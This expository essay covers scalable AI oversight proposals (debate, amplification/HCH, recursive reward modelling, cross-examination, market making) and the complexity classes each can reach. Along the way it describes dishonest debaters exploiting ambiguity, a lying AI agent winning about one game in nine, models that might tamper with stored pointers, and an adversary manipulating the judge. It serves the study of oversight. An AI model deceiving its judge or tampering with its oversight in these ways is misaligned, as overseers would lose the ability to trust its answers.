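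Bun explains the construction as the same game as the debate about tripling numbers. If the machine answers yes, Alice names the true midpoint every time, so both halves are always true and the last step passes H's check. If the machine doesn't answer yes, no midpoint can make both halves true, so Bob challenges a false half every time and the last step fails. Alice therefore has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes, which proves the theorem. With m at 1,000, the debate lasts 1,000 rounds, though the machine could run for as many as 10³⁰¹ steps.

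### Why debate goes no further than PSPACE

Theorem 1 shows that debate can settle every question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues title this part of their paper "DEBATE = PSPACE", an equality that also requires the converse, that no debate of this kind can settle a question outside PSPACE. To prove the converse, it is enough to describe an algorithm that uses polynomial memory to work out who would win any such debate under optimal play.

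The algorithm goes through every possible debate, reusing the same memory for each. It treats each statement as a string of bits. It sets the first bit to 0 and works out who wins, then does the same with the first bit set to 1. If Alice chooses that bit, she wins if either value leads to her winning, but if Bob chooses it, she wins only if both do. The algorithm handles each later bit in the same way, and when every bit has a value, it runs H to determine the winner.

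Rao calculates the memory this takes for a quantified Boolean formula. Let S(k) be the memory needed when there are k bits left to choose, and let m now be the length of the formula. Then

S(k) = S(k − 1) + O(m)

where O(m) means an amount at most proportional to m. The algorithm needs S(k − 1) only once, because the second attempt reuses the space that the first attempt has freed. With no bits left to choose, it needs O(m) to evaluate the formula, so k bits take O(mk) in total. For a debate with some other polynomial-time judge, the algorithm also needs room to run H, but H can't use more than a polynomial amount of memory in polynomial time.

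For example, on Bun's first formula, ∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ y) ∧ z, the algorithm in Beame's lecture notes *PSPACE-completeness, Savitch’s Theorem* (2016) starts with x and y at 0 and finds that neither value of z makes the formula true. Bob could win by choosing y = 0, so the algorithm rejects x = 0 without trying y = 1. It then sets x to 1 and finds that z = 1 works for both values of y. It has tried six of the eight combinations, but at any time it stored only the current three values and its place in the formula.

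The equality holds for debates of polynomial total length in which both sides see every statement. Within those limits, better debaters can't help the judge settle problems outside PSPACE, because the proof already assumes perfect play.

Some questions will be too hard to settle in a debate of the length available. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent that admits this, but only if it can defend the admission. Suppose the question is who wins a game of Go from some position, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice can say that the game will go on too long to settle. Bob then tries to beat her within 100 moves, while she tries to hold out. If he wins in time, the game was short enough to settle. If he doesn't, Alice was right that the debate couldn't settle it. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite mathematicians who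 have constructed artificial games that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves.

### One line of play and the whole tree

In the debate about primes, H tests one number out of 16 and never sees a full count. Irving and colleagues describe the reason for an answer as the entire tree of possible arguments and replies. With ten possible statements at each of 20 turns, the tree contains 10²⁰ complete debates, and the judge sees one.

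That one debate is informative because of how the debaters chose it. If Alice and Bob both play optimally, neither could have got a better result by making a different statement, so whoever wins their debate also wins the whole tree. In the same way, a novice at Go can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals. The stronger and more evenly matched the players are, the more the novice can learn about the opening from the result.

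The evidence is different in kind from an NP witness. A group of 300 mutual friends proves its point even if the person who found it is a fool or a liar. A debate that Alice wins proves only that Bob's actual replies failed, and Bob may have missed a better one. To prove her case without relying on Bob, Alice would need to show a winning answer to everything he could have said. With ten turns each and ten options per turn, that would mean showing 10¹⁰ complete lines of play. So a debate reaches beyond NP only by relying on the skill of the losing side. (A judge who can toss coins can also reach PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover, with no opponent.)

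Irving and colleagues argue that most long arguments are long because they branch. A report on where to go on holiday may cover beaches, weather, cost and passports, but a debate follows only the point the two sides still dispute. Other arguments look long because each step depends on the one before. For those, one debater can state the result of the first half, and the other can choose which half to dispute, as in the tripling example.

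The judge may not even need to read the whole transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many times a judge has to look something up in it, and finds that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE with a number of lookups that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. Doubling the length therefore adds only a fixed number of lookups.

The debaters also have to commit to their claims as they go. Alice loses the debate about primes because she can't move the extra prime to another part of the range once Bob has chosen a half. Irving and colleagues measured the value of commitment in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two AI agents saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed, one at a time. One agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They chose pixels by searching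 through possible games, much as a chess program does.

When the judge saw six pixels picked at random, it named the correct digit 59.4% of the time. When the agents picked the six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could win through any wrong guess by the judge. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest agent won 85.2% of debates with commitment and 59.7% without it.

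Unlike the judge in Theorem 1, this judge makes mistakes, and even at best the honest agent lost about one game in nine. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the agents could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest agent therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank pixel where the 8 would have had ink.

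## How much can a person work out by consulting copies of themselves?

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and in their May 2018 paper on debate they matched the two proposals to two definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to games with polynomially many moves, and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth. Recursion here means answering a question by asking smaller questions of the same kind, and the depth is the number of levels from the original question down to the ones that need no further help. Christiano and colleagues name no complexity class in their October 2018 paper on amplification. They come closest when they write that, if all goes well, training will leave a model that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

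### Sixty-four inputs, six levels

The wildcard task from the amplification paper is a small example. In it, H adds up the values of a function f over every input that matches a pattern. The pattern \*\*\*\*\*\* matches all 64 six-bit inputs. Each level of copies fills in one more star, so no stars are left after six levels. At the bottom, 64 copies each look up one value of f, and the 63 copies above them each do one addition. With n stars there would be 2ⁿ copies at the bottom but only n levels, so a team can be exponentially large and still have polynomial depth.

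One computer could do the whole team's work by simulating the copies one at a time and reusing the same memory, like the algorithm that works out who wins a debate. At any moment it would have at most one unfinished calculation per level. The memory needed is roughly the number of levels times the memory one copy needs, so recursion of polynomial depth with short messages can't solve problems outside PSPACE.

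It can also reach all of PSPACE, and another task from the same paper suggests how. The model is given a rule that shuffles up to 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To follow an item through 2k shuffles, H asks where it is after k, then asks where an item starting from that position would be after another k. In the earlier tripling example, a copy can find the result of eight steps from 7 by asking for the result of four steps from 7, which is 67, and then for the result of four steps from 67. Halving eight steps down to single steps this way takes three levels.

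As in the proof of Theorem 1, if a machine with m bits of memory answers at all, it does so within 2ᵐ steps. Copies can find that answer by repeatedly halving the number of steps, through m levels, and each question needs to contain only one snapshot and a step count. Every problem in PSPACE can therefore be solved by a recursion of polynomial depth.

### What an opponent saves

A debate about the wildcard sum, like the debate about primes, would follow a single path through this tree, and after six rounds H would look up one value of f. In amplification, the answer at the top depends on every other answer in the tree.

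Each training round splits a question only once and uses the current model to answer the smaller questions, so nobody has to run the whole tree. Christiano and colleagues needed about 10,000 calls to the hand-coded H for the wildcard task, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples for tasks of this kind. But mistakes accumulate from the bottom of the tree to the top. In the shuffling task, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because each correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below.

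Irving and colleagues use the holiday question to show where debate has the advantage. Suppose there are a thousand destinations and H can compare two at a time. In amplification, copies of H can run a ten-level knockout tournament. A debate takes two statements, however many destinations there are. Bob can search every destination for one that beats Alice's, whereas in amplification H has to think of the useful questions.

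How much the copies help depends on how many levels of them are allowed. Christiano and colleagues sketch how H might compare two designs for a public transport system. H asks about usefulness, cost and risks. The copy working on cost asks about construction and maintenance, and the copy working on construction asks for comparable projects and what they cost. If H and every copy asked ten questions each, the first three levels below H would contain 1,110 copies in total.

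More generally, if the number of levels is fixed and each copy can ask only polynomially many questions, the tree contains polynomially many copies. For example, if each copy asks n³ questions, the fourth level down has n¹² copies. A polynomial-time algorithm could do all of their work, so amplification with a fixed depth stays within P, whereas a debate with two statements reaches Σ2. This difference disappears once the depth can grow with the question, because a knockout among 2ⁿ destinations needs only n levels.

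Amplification could also include an adversary. Irving and colleagues divide it into three parts: a Questioner that writes subquestions, an Answerer that answers them, and a Checker that combines the answers. The Answerer resembles a debater and the Checker resembles the judge, but the Questioner learns by imitating a human's subquestions. If developers instead trained the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies, shallow amplification would no longer be weaker than shallow debate. Developers could also make debate more like amplification by training the debaters partly on statements written by people.

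Irving and colleagues describe an "approximate equivalence" between debate and amplification but say that it is far from exact. Debate gives feedback on the whole game, while amplification gives it on each step. Debate assumes that, in front of a human judge, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Ordinary amplification assumes that it is harder to lie than to question a lie when a human asks the questions. Christiano and colleagues add that in amplification an independent copy answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answer comes from a debater defending one side of the original question.

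### Handing on the whole tape

In July 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published formal proofs about weak and strong HCH, while working out classes for several other training proposals too. In these proofs H is a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult a model, M, as an oracle. M trains to imitate what H says after consulting M. If the training succeeds perfectly, then for every question q

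M(q) = H(q, M)

Christiano had placed the same condition, J = R[J], on his considered judgment. Amplification accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy that makes every M meeting this condition answer correctly.

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. The proof considers a problem that some Turing machine solves using polynomial memory. H receives the original question and the machine's current state, tape contents, and read/write head position. If the machine has finished, H reports its answer. If not, H carries out one step, asks M the same question about the updated tape, and repeats M's reply.

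Copying out the tape is the slowest part of H's job, and it takes polynomial time because the tape is polynomially long. The proof that M is right works backwards. A copy that sees a halted machine gives the right verdict, so the copy one step earlier repeats that verdict, and so on back to the start.

This is very close to Christiano's earlier argument about computations that fit in a gigabyte, except that the memory limit grows with the question. Each copy asks only one question, so the copies form a chain rather than a tree. The chain can be exponentially long, because there is one copy for each step and a machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps. The halving method needs only polynomially many levels for the same problem.

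Hubinger's proof uses far more depth than PSPACE requires, so a person who can consult copies to any depth might be able to solve harder problems. The obstacle is that a machine that runs for exponentially long can write on exponentially many tape cells, and H can't fit them all into a question.

### Asking about one cell at a time

Later that month, Hubinger got around this obstacle with some help from Sam Eisenstat. Each copy answers a question about one cell of the tape at one moment, so nobody needs to see the whole tape. A reader had sketched much the same solution in a comment on the first proof.

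Consider a simple machine that moves right along its tape, changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, until it reaches a blank. Here it starts with 011, and the arrow marks the head:

| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ▸ 0 | 1 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | ▸ 1 | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | ▸ 1 | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ▸ blank |

Suppose a copy has to say what is in cell 3 at time 3. The head moves only one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cells 2, 3 and 4 at time 2. The copy asks a different copy about each of these cells and hears "0", "1, with the head here" and "blank". It knows that the machine changes a 1 to a 0 and moves on, so it answers "0". Those three copies have to ask about time 1 in the same way. Copies asked about time 0 can read the answers off the original input.

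The lecture slides *Alternation* give the general form of this rule, in which the contents of cell p at time t + 1 depend on cells p − 1, p and p + 1 at time t. For machines with more than one internal state, the mark for the head also has to record the state. Hubinger's version uses the same idea but counts cells from the head instead of from the end of the tape.

Now suppose a machine runs for 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. It can visit at most about a million cells, so a time and a position take 20 bits each. Each copy therefore receives the original question plus about 40 bits, whereas passing on the whole tape could mean writing out a million symbols. The first copy calculates a time by which the machine must have finished and asks what the verdict cell contains at that time. That question leads to three about the previous step, each of those leads to three more, and so on for about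 a million levels. If every question went to a new copy, there would be roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ copies.

For any problem in EXP, some machine finishes within 2ᵐ steps, where m is polynomial in the length of the question. A time and a position take about 2m bits, which H can read and write in polynomial time, so weak HCH accesses EXP. The questions can't loop, which was one of the early worries about HCH, because each concerns an earlier moment than the question that led to it.

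This result also proves that, with enough copies, H can answer some questions that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer alone, because P and EXP are known to differ. Reaching only PSPACE would not prove this, since P and PSPACE might be equal.

### Depth and length

The PSPACE and EXP results don't conflict, because they place different limits on the recursion. Irving and colleagues limit its depth to a polynomial, while Hubinger's second proof limits only the length of the questions. A computer that works through the tree one copy at a time has to keep notes for every level it has started. That means six sets of notes for the wildcard sum but a million for the machine above, and an exponential number of levels would take it past polynomial memory. If H's questions have polynomial length, the depth determines the class:

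| Levels of recursion | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | P |
| Polynomial in the length of the question | PSPACE |
| No limit | EXP |

The last two rows correspond to an older theorem from complexity theory. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer study a machine that can split into several processes at any step. Each process runs separately, reports "accept" or "reject" to its parent, and stops. At a "there exists" step, the parent accepts if any of its offspring accept. At a "for all" step, it accepts only if they all do. The processes can communicate only with their parents and offspring, just as a person in weak HCH can communicate only with whoever asked the question and the copies they consult. The main difference is that H can combine the replies using any polynomial-time computation, not just "any" or "all".

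Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating Turing machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE when given polynomial time, and exactly those in EXP when given polynomial memory. A time limit restricts how many times in a row a process and its descendants can split, which limits the depth of the tree of processes. A memory limit restricts only how much each process can hold, just as weak HCH restricts the length of each question.

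The debates in Theorem 1 have polynomially many statements, which limits their depth. A debate could instead work like chess on an n-by-n board, where each position is short enough to write down but the number of turns has no limit. Such debates would reach EXP too, so it would be misleading to call amplification inherently stronger than debate.

In practice, though, the debaters have to finish a debate before the judge can pick a winner, so an exponentially long debate is useless for training. Amplification trains on one split at a time and never has to run the whole tree. But a deeper tree can still take more training. If the model learned only one level per round and never generalised to deeper ones, the million-step machine would take about a million rounds.

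### Why short questions go no further than EXP

Hubinger's proofs give lower bounds, so they leave open whether weak HCH could solve even harder problems. It can't if its questions have a fixed maximum length, because the number of possible questions is then limited.

Another task from the amplification paper illustrates this on a small scale. The first eight of its 64 variables have given values, and each of the others is a function of two earlier variables. When asked for a variable's value, H asks for the two values it depends on. If each variable depends on the two just before it, finding the last value this way takes more than a trillion questions. But only 64 of those questions are different, so someone who wrote down each answer the first time could finish after working out 64 values.

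The same approach works for weak HCH. Suppose no question can be longer than m bits, where m is polynomial in the length of the original question. Then there are fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ possible questions. An algorithm can make a table with a row for each question and a blank space for its answer. It then runs H on each question, using the table to supply the replies H asks for. If H needs an answer that is still blank, the algorithm leaves that row blank for now. Otherwise it fills in H's answer. It keeps going through the table until a complete pass adds nothing new.

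Every pass except the last fills at least one row, so there are at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ passes. Each pass runs H at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ times, which gives at most 2²ᵐ⁺² runs of a polynomial-time algorithm and takes exponential time. By the end, the table has an answer for every question that HCH can settle through a finite tree of copies, and only questions that lead into a circle stay blank. Chandra and colleagues use a similar procedure, which labels every possible state of their machine "unknown" and then updates the labels until they stop changing.

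For the million-step machine, there are about a trillion combinations of time and position. That is far fewer than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ copies, so almost all of the copies would be answering questions that others had already answered.

Weak HCH with a fixed polynomial limit on length therefore solves exactly the problems in EXP. The limit has to depend on the original question. If it depended only on the question each copy received, each copy could pass on a question slightly longer than its own. H would still run in time polynomial in the length of its input, but after enough levels the questions could reach any length. Hubinger's first proof would then work for a tape of any length, and weak HCH would no longer be limited to EXP.

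### Pointers and the whole of R

Strong HCH lets H handle texts of any length by using pointers, and the text behind a pointer can contain more pointers. Pointers let Hubinger return to the simpler method of the first proof. H now passes on only the current symbol and pointers to the tape on either side, as in Ought's version of a Turing machine.

Suppose the machine that swaps 0s and 1s has reached a 1 somewhere on a very long tape. The tape to the left is behind pointer #7 and the tape to the right is behind #9. H has to change the 1 to a 0 and move right, which takes three actions:

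1. H writes a new text, "0, then #7", and gives it the label #10.
2. H opens #9, which reads "1, then #8".
3. H asks the next copy to continue from a 1, with #10 on the left and #8 on the right.

Each step takes the same work whether the tape has ten cells or 10³⁰, so H can follow any Turing machine one step at a time, using one copy per step. If the machine halts, the last copy sees its answer and the others pass it back. Strong HCH therefore accesses R, including problems that take far longer than exponential time.

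Adding more copies doesn't let strong HCH work out anything a computer couldn't eventually work out. Chandra and colleagues proved that even with unlimited time and memory, their branching machines accept exactly the same sets of inputs as ordinary Turing machines. For example, strong HCH can't decide in general whether a program will ever stop. If H follows the program step by step and it runs forever, no copy ever reaches the end and reports back.

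The proof also assumes that a pointer always opens the exact text stored there. If a faulty or hostile system changed a single symbol behind #7, a later copy could read the wrong symbol and corrupt the rest of the computation. That copy couldn't detect the change, because it sees only a few symbols and doesn't remember earlier steps. The model therefore mustn't be able to tamper with the stored texts.

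In Ought's design, copies can create new texts but can't alter existing ones, partly to keep each copy's job clear. Ought gives each copy the instruction "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If a copy could change a text that others in the tree were using, it would affect their work without going through whoever asked for its help, and it would be less clear what the copy should do.

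Labels such as #7 can also become too long for H to read. The descriptions in the EXP proof, such as "cell 5 at time 900", already work rather like pointers, except that the copies have to work out the contents afresh each time. These descriptions get longer as the machine runs for longer, and beyond exponential time H cannot read them. Similarly, if a computation stores 2 to the power of 2ⁿ different texts, most of them need labels about 2ⁿ bits long. The system could restart the numbering in each message so that H saw only short labels, but it would then have to keep track of the full addresses itself. The proof that uses labels does not count this work, and it assumes unlimited storage for the texts.

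## Which classes were assigned to other oversight proposals?

Six months after the debate paper, researchers at DeepMind applied the same analogy to their own proposal, reward modelling. A user gives feedback on an AI agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well with the second model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) compares this with solving problems in NP. The agent proposes a behaviour x and the user checks it, much as H checks a proposed round trip on a road map.

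Some behaviour is too complicated for a user to check alone. To rate a fantasy novel, for example, someone has to read all of it. Leike and colleagues suggest first training assistants to summarise the plot, check the spelling and follow how the characters develop. The user can train these assistants with reward modelling too, because a summary is easier to judge than a novel. The assistants then help the user train the agent that writes the novel. Recursive reward modelling repeats this process with harder and harder tasks.

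An assistant turns ∃x H(x) into ∃x ∀y H(x, y). The "for all" makes sense if the assistant helps by finding the worst flaw in x. For example, if the agent writes a novel x and the assistant can't find any passage y that spoils it, the user can accept the novel. Each further level of assistants adds another alternating quantifier, so k levels correspond to Σk.

Leike and colleagues draw on the analogy to argue that the widespread belief that P ≠ NP supports their assumption that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. This support is fairly weak, because P ≠ NP would mean only that some problems have answers that are easier to check than to find, and writing novels may not be one of them. Leike and colleagues also give an exception to their assumption, which is that judging a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard as answering the question, unless the agent has to explain its answer.

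Almost every formal statement mathematicians care about has a finite number of alternating quantifiers, so recursive reward modelling may cover a very general range of tasks. But a statement with few quantifiers isn't necessarily within reach of a scheme with few levels, because quantifiers in mathematics often range over infinitely many things. For example, "For every number n there is a prime larger than n" has only two quantifiers, but it concerns numbers of every size. An assistant whose messages have a length limit can only challenge it for values of n that fit in a message.

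### What it means to access a class

Hubinger's proofs about HCH were part of a wider comparison of training proposals in July 2020. The proofs and the wider comparison use the same assumptions: H is a polynomial-time algorithm, H can consult the models as oracles during training, and there is no limit on what the trained models can compute.

Each proposal trains a model M to minimise a loss, which measures how badly M is doing. As with amplification, a proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every optimal M answer correctly. Here, "optimal" means having the lowest possible loss. If several models tie for the lowest loss, they must all answer correctly.

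The definition doesn't require H to be able to verify M's answers. Someone who knows that M is optimal can trust it on any problem in the class, but without that knowledge they may have no way to tell whether a particular answer is right.

Hubinger's first list put market making alone in EXP, and put three other proposals in PSPACE: amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling. Six days later, Hubinger moved all three up to EXP. The corrected list is:

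| Class | Proposals proved to access it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

These classes are all lower bounds. For six days, market making seemed to have a higher class than amplification, but only because Hubinger had not yet shown that the same proof worked for both.

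Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling are closely related to ordinary amplification. *A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes all three in terms of a human who answers questions with a model's help. In ordinary amplification, the next model learns to imitate this human. In approval-based amplification, it learns from the human's approval, and in recursive reward modelling, it learns from a reward function the human specifies.

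In Hubinger's proof, all three proposals access EXP because an optimal M gives the same answers under each. H works out its own answer with M's help, then gives M more approval the closer M's answer is to that one. If H would answer 19, M gets the most approval for answering 19, so an optimal M gives the answer it would have given if it had learned by imitation. A reward model that predicts this approval perfectly has the same effect. But this strategy gives up one of the main attractions of reward modelling. Leike and colleagues wanted agents to find solutions that no human would have recommended, like a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, and an agent rewarded only for matching H's answer has no incentive to look for them.

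### Questioning a copy that missed the rest of the debate

Cross-examination came out of experiments with people. *Writeup* describes debates about physics puzzles that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019. One person argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and a judge had up to ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The aim was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but dishonest debaters kept using ambiguous words to avoid being caught.

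In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever half of the argument the opponent attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that half true. Honest debaters couldn't reliably explain the trick within the limit of 250 characters per argument.

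With cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from just after the opponent made the claim. This copy hasn't seen which half later came under attack, so it doesn't know which meaning will be convenient. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflowing. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it gives different answers when asked again, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge.

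Developers can do this with an AI system by rerunning it from an earlier point in the debate. Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues suggest substitutes. In one, the debaters go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprises the questioner. In another, which they hadn't tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers the question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate.

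### A floor with a trillion tiles

Cross-examination also lets a debater defend a solution far too big to write down. In the NEXP problem described earlier, the goal is to cover a square floor 2ⁿ tiles wide so that every edge matches. If n is 20, the floor has about a trillion tiles. Alice claims she can cover it, and Bob disagrees.

In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask which tile goes in a certain place and then ask about the place next to it. Alice could choose a second tile that matches the first without a plan for the rest of the floor. With cross-examination, Bob puts the two questions to separate copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate. Neither copy knows what Bob asked the other, so they can be sure of matching only if both work from the same plan.

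If the floor can be covered, Alice's copies can all use the same correct plan, and Bob will never find a mismatch. If it can't, every plan has a mismatch. Bob has unlimited computing power and knows how Alice's copies will answer, so he can find the mismatch and ask about those two places. H then compares the two edges. If Alice's copies vary their answers to hide the mismatch, Bob can repeat a question until he gets two different answers. Barnes and colleagues let debaters ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show.

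Theorists can translate any problem in NEXP into a tiling problem like this one if the question can also specify a few of the starting tiles. Debate with cross-examination therefore accesses NEXP. Barnes and colleagues explain the gain using a long computation whose intermediate states are too big for the judge to read. In the tripling example, Alice had to write down the number at the halfway point, which stopped her from changing it later. She can't write down an exponentially large state, but she can be held to the answers her copies give about each part of it.

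Police do something similar when they question two suspects in separate rooms, and complexity theorists call the mathematical version a multi-prover interactive proof. In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that a polynomial-time verifier who can toss coins can settle any problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who can't communicate, even if the provers planned their lies together beforehand. This verifier has no Bob to find the mismatch. A trillion-tile floor has about two trillion pairs of neighbouring tiles, so random checks would almost always miss a single bad pair. The proof therefore first recodes the witness so that any flaw shows up in many places.

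Bob can find the bad pair only if he can predict Alice's copies. Suppose Alice can make plans with just one bad pair and put it anywhere. If her copies shared a secret random choice of where to put it, they would all answer consistently and Bob wouldn't know where to look. Barnes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows.

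But a dishonest debater then has to coordinate with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose if they make different moves and have no way to agree on a move in secret. They think cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no combination of strategies that neither side would want to change, and that training might therefore be unstable. This would also be a problem for Hubinger's definition, which only requires optimal models to answer correctly. If no optimal models exist, the requirement is trivially met.

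Some later papers use "cross-examination" for a simpler procedure. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), one debater goes through a randomised computation, stating how likely each next bit is to be a 1. The other can accept each claim or stop the debate to dispute it, and the judge then checks the disputed claim. *Debate is efficient with your time* also has one debater carry out a computation while the other points to a single error. Neither procedure involves questioning earlier copies, so the NEXP result doesn't apply to them.

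### A predictor and an adversary

Hubinger proposed market making in June 2020, in *AI safety via market making*. A model, M, predicts what H will think about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model, Adv, writes an argument to shift that prediction as far as possible. M then predicts again with the argument as input, and these two steps repeat until M's prediction stops changing. H then gives a final answer based on all the arguments.

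M does well if its predictions are close to H's final answer, and Adv does well if its arguments change M's predictions a lot. After training, developers keep M and discard Adv. If training has worked, M can immediately give the answer H would have reached by the end, without the arguments.

The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, in which M sets the price and Adv is the trader. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if H ends up saying "yes", and a trader knows an argument that would raise the chance of a "yes" to 70%. The trader can buy shares, present the argument and expect to make 30 cents on each one. If the price stays at 40 cents when such traders are free to act, probably no remaining argument would change it.

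The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in a reply to the post that market making corresponds only to NP. Suppose the task is to add up a thousand numbers, and each argument can mention only two numbers and their sum. A debate would take about ten rounds, because the debaters can repeatedly halve the list. Market making would take about a thousand arguments, because H has no reason to believe what Adv says about the sum of half the list.

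Hubinger's solution was to let Adv cite M's predictions. Suppose the numbers are 3, 8, 2 and 6, and M predicts that H will say they add up to 20. Adv can point out that M gives 11 for the first two numbers and 8 for the last two, and that 11 + 8 = 19. H only has to check that one addition. M's totals for the pairs should be right, because otherwise Adv could have corrected them in the same way. Adv can shift M's prediction unless M predicts 19 from the start.

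The EXP proof applies this idea to a Turing machine. H listens only to arguments that use M's predictions about a few tape cells to work out what the machine does next. Weak HCH uses essentially the same method. With pointers, an argument can refer to the whole tape, and market making accesses R. Market making can thus correspond to NP, EXP or R, depending on what Adv's arguments may refer to.

Shah was not convinced that H could safely rely on M's predictions. M might predict that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. Both are false, but each supports the other, and H would find no error in the algebra connecting them. Hubinger replied that, in theory, H can require every claim to rest on simpler ones, as the sum of four numbers rests on the sums of pairs. Shah agreed that this could work for simple algorithmic problems but thought it was often unclear what would count as a simpler case.

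Adv also has to be myopic, meaning it optimizes only for the effect of its next argument. If it planned ahead, it could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each one. Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage, because it may be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans.

A stable prediction may still be wrong. A commenter suggested that Adv's first argument might manipulate H into ignoring everything after it, which would stop M's prediction from changing. Despite this concern, *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since adopted market making as a framework for systems that combine several language models.

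### Is a larger class better?

No one has proved that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are different classes, just as no one has proved that NP and PSPACE are. If PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are the same, adding cross-examination to debate would not let it solve any new problems.

The proposals higher up the list also require more of the system that H supervises. In an ordinary debate, H can read everything the debaters say and needs only an opponent good enough to expose a lie. In the EXP proofs, H accepts M's answers to questions that it can't check, and one wrong answer may change the final verdict. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes by the assistants in recursive reward modelling would grow from one level to the next or whether developers could design the training to correct them. Cross-examination also requires that copies can't pass each other secrets. To reach R, H also needs the tamper-proof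 pointers that strong HCH relies on.

For people choosing between proposals, a proposal's complexity class may matter less than the failure its mechanism prevents. Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination because dishonest debaters were getting away with ambiguity. They report that it seemed to help in practice, but give no figures comparing debates with and without it. Any such benefit doesn't depend on whether NEXP is larger than PSPACE. Market making has a proof that it accesses R, but no comparable experiment accompanies that proof.

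Some researchers are trying to reduce the assumptions behind oversight proposals. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. It studies proofs in which a weak verifier questions a single model, which removes the need for an honest opponent of equal strength.

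## What does the result assume about the judge?

Theorem 1 replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. H never makes a mistake and can carry out any polynomial-time procedure. Whoever sets up the debate can pick a different H for each problem. Irving and colleagues knew that people don't meet these assumptions, and they discuss at length how a human judge might fail. Some of the assumptions have proved easier to relax than others.

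### A judge made to order

The theorem lets the judge H depend on the problem, so each problem can have a judge with the knowledge it requires. For example, debaters need a judge who can test whether a number is prime if they are counting primes, and one who knows the rule for a single step if they are debating what a physical process does after a trillion steps. In practice, the judge is fixed before the question is known and has to handle any question that comes up.

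The same judge could handle every problem in PSPACE, so in one respect the freedom to choose a different judge for each problem matters little. The proof turns every question in PSPACE into a quantified Boolean formula, and judging a debate about a formula only involves filling in the debaters' choices and working out whether the result is true. Only the translation into a formula changes from problem to problem, and somebody has to supply it in advance. For Go, that means writing down the rules, but nobody knows how to write down rules that settle whether a plan for protecting a computer network is good.

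The freedom to choose H can also give H knowledge that nobody has. A problem belongs to P if a fast algorithm for it exists, whether or not anyone has found it. One reader of Hubinger's proofs pointed out that a program can ignore its input and print a proof of Fermat's last theorem in constant time, because the proof is already stored inside it.

Irving and colleagues consider how far a judge could get without understanding the subject. Suppose a proof runs to thousands of pages of unfamiliar mathematics, and Alice claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The debate can narrow the dispute to one inference, but that inference may still contain many terms the judge doesn't know. In their example, both sides agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies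 that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can see that its uniqueness follows from the three agreed statements, and rule against her. Alice can't then reject those statements one by one, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

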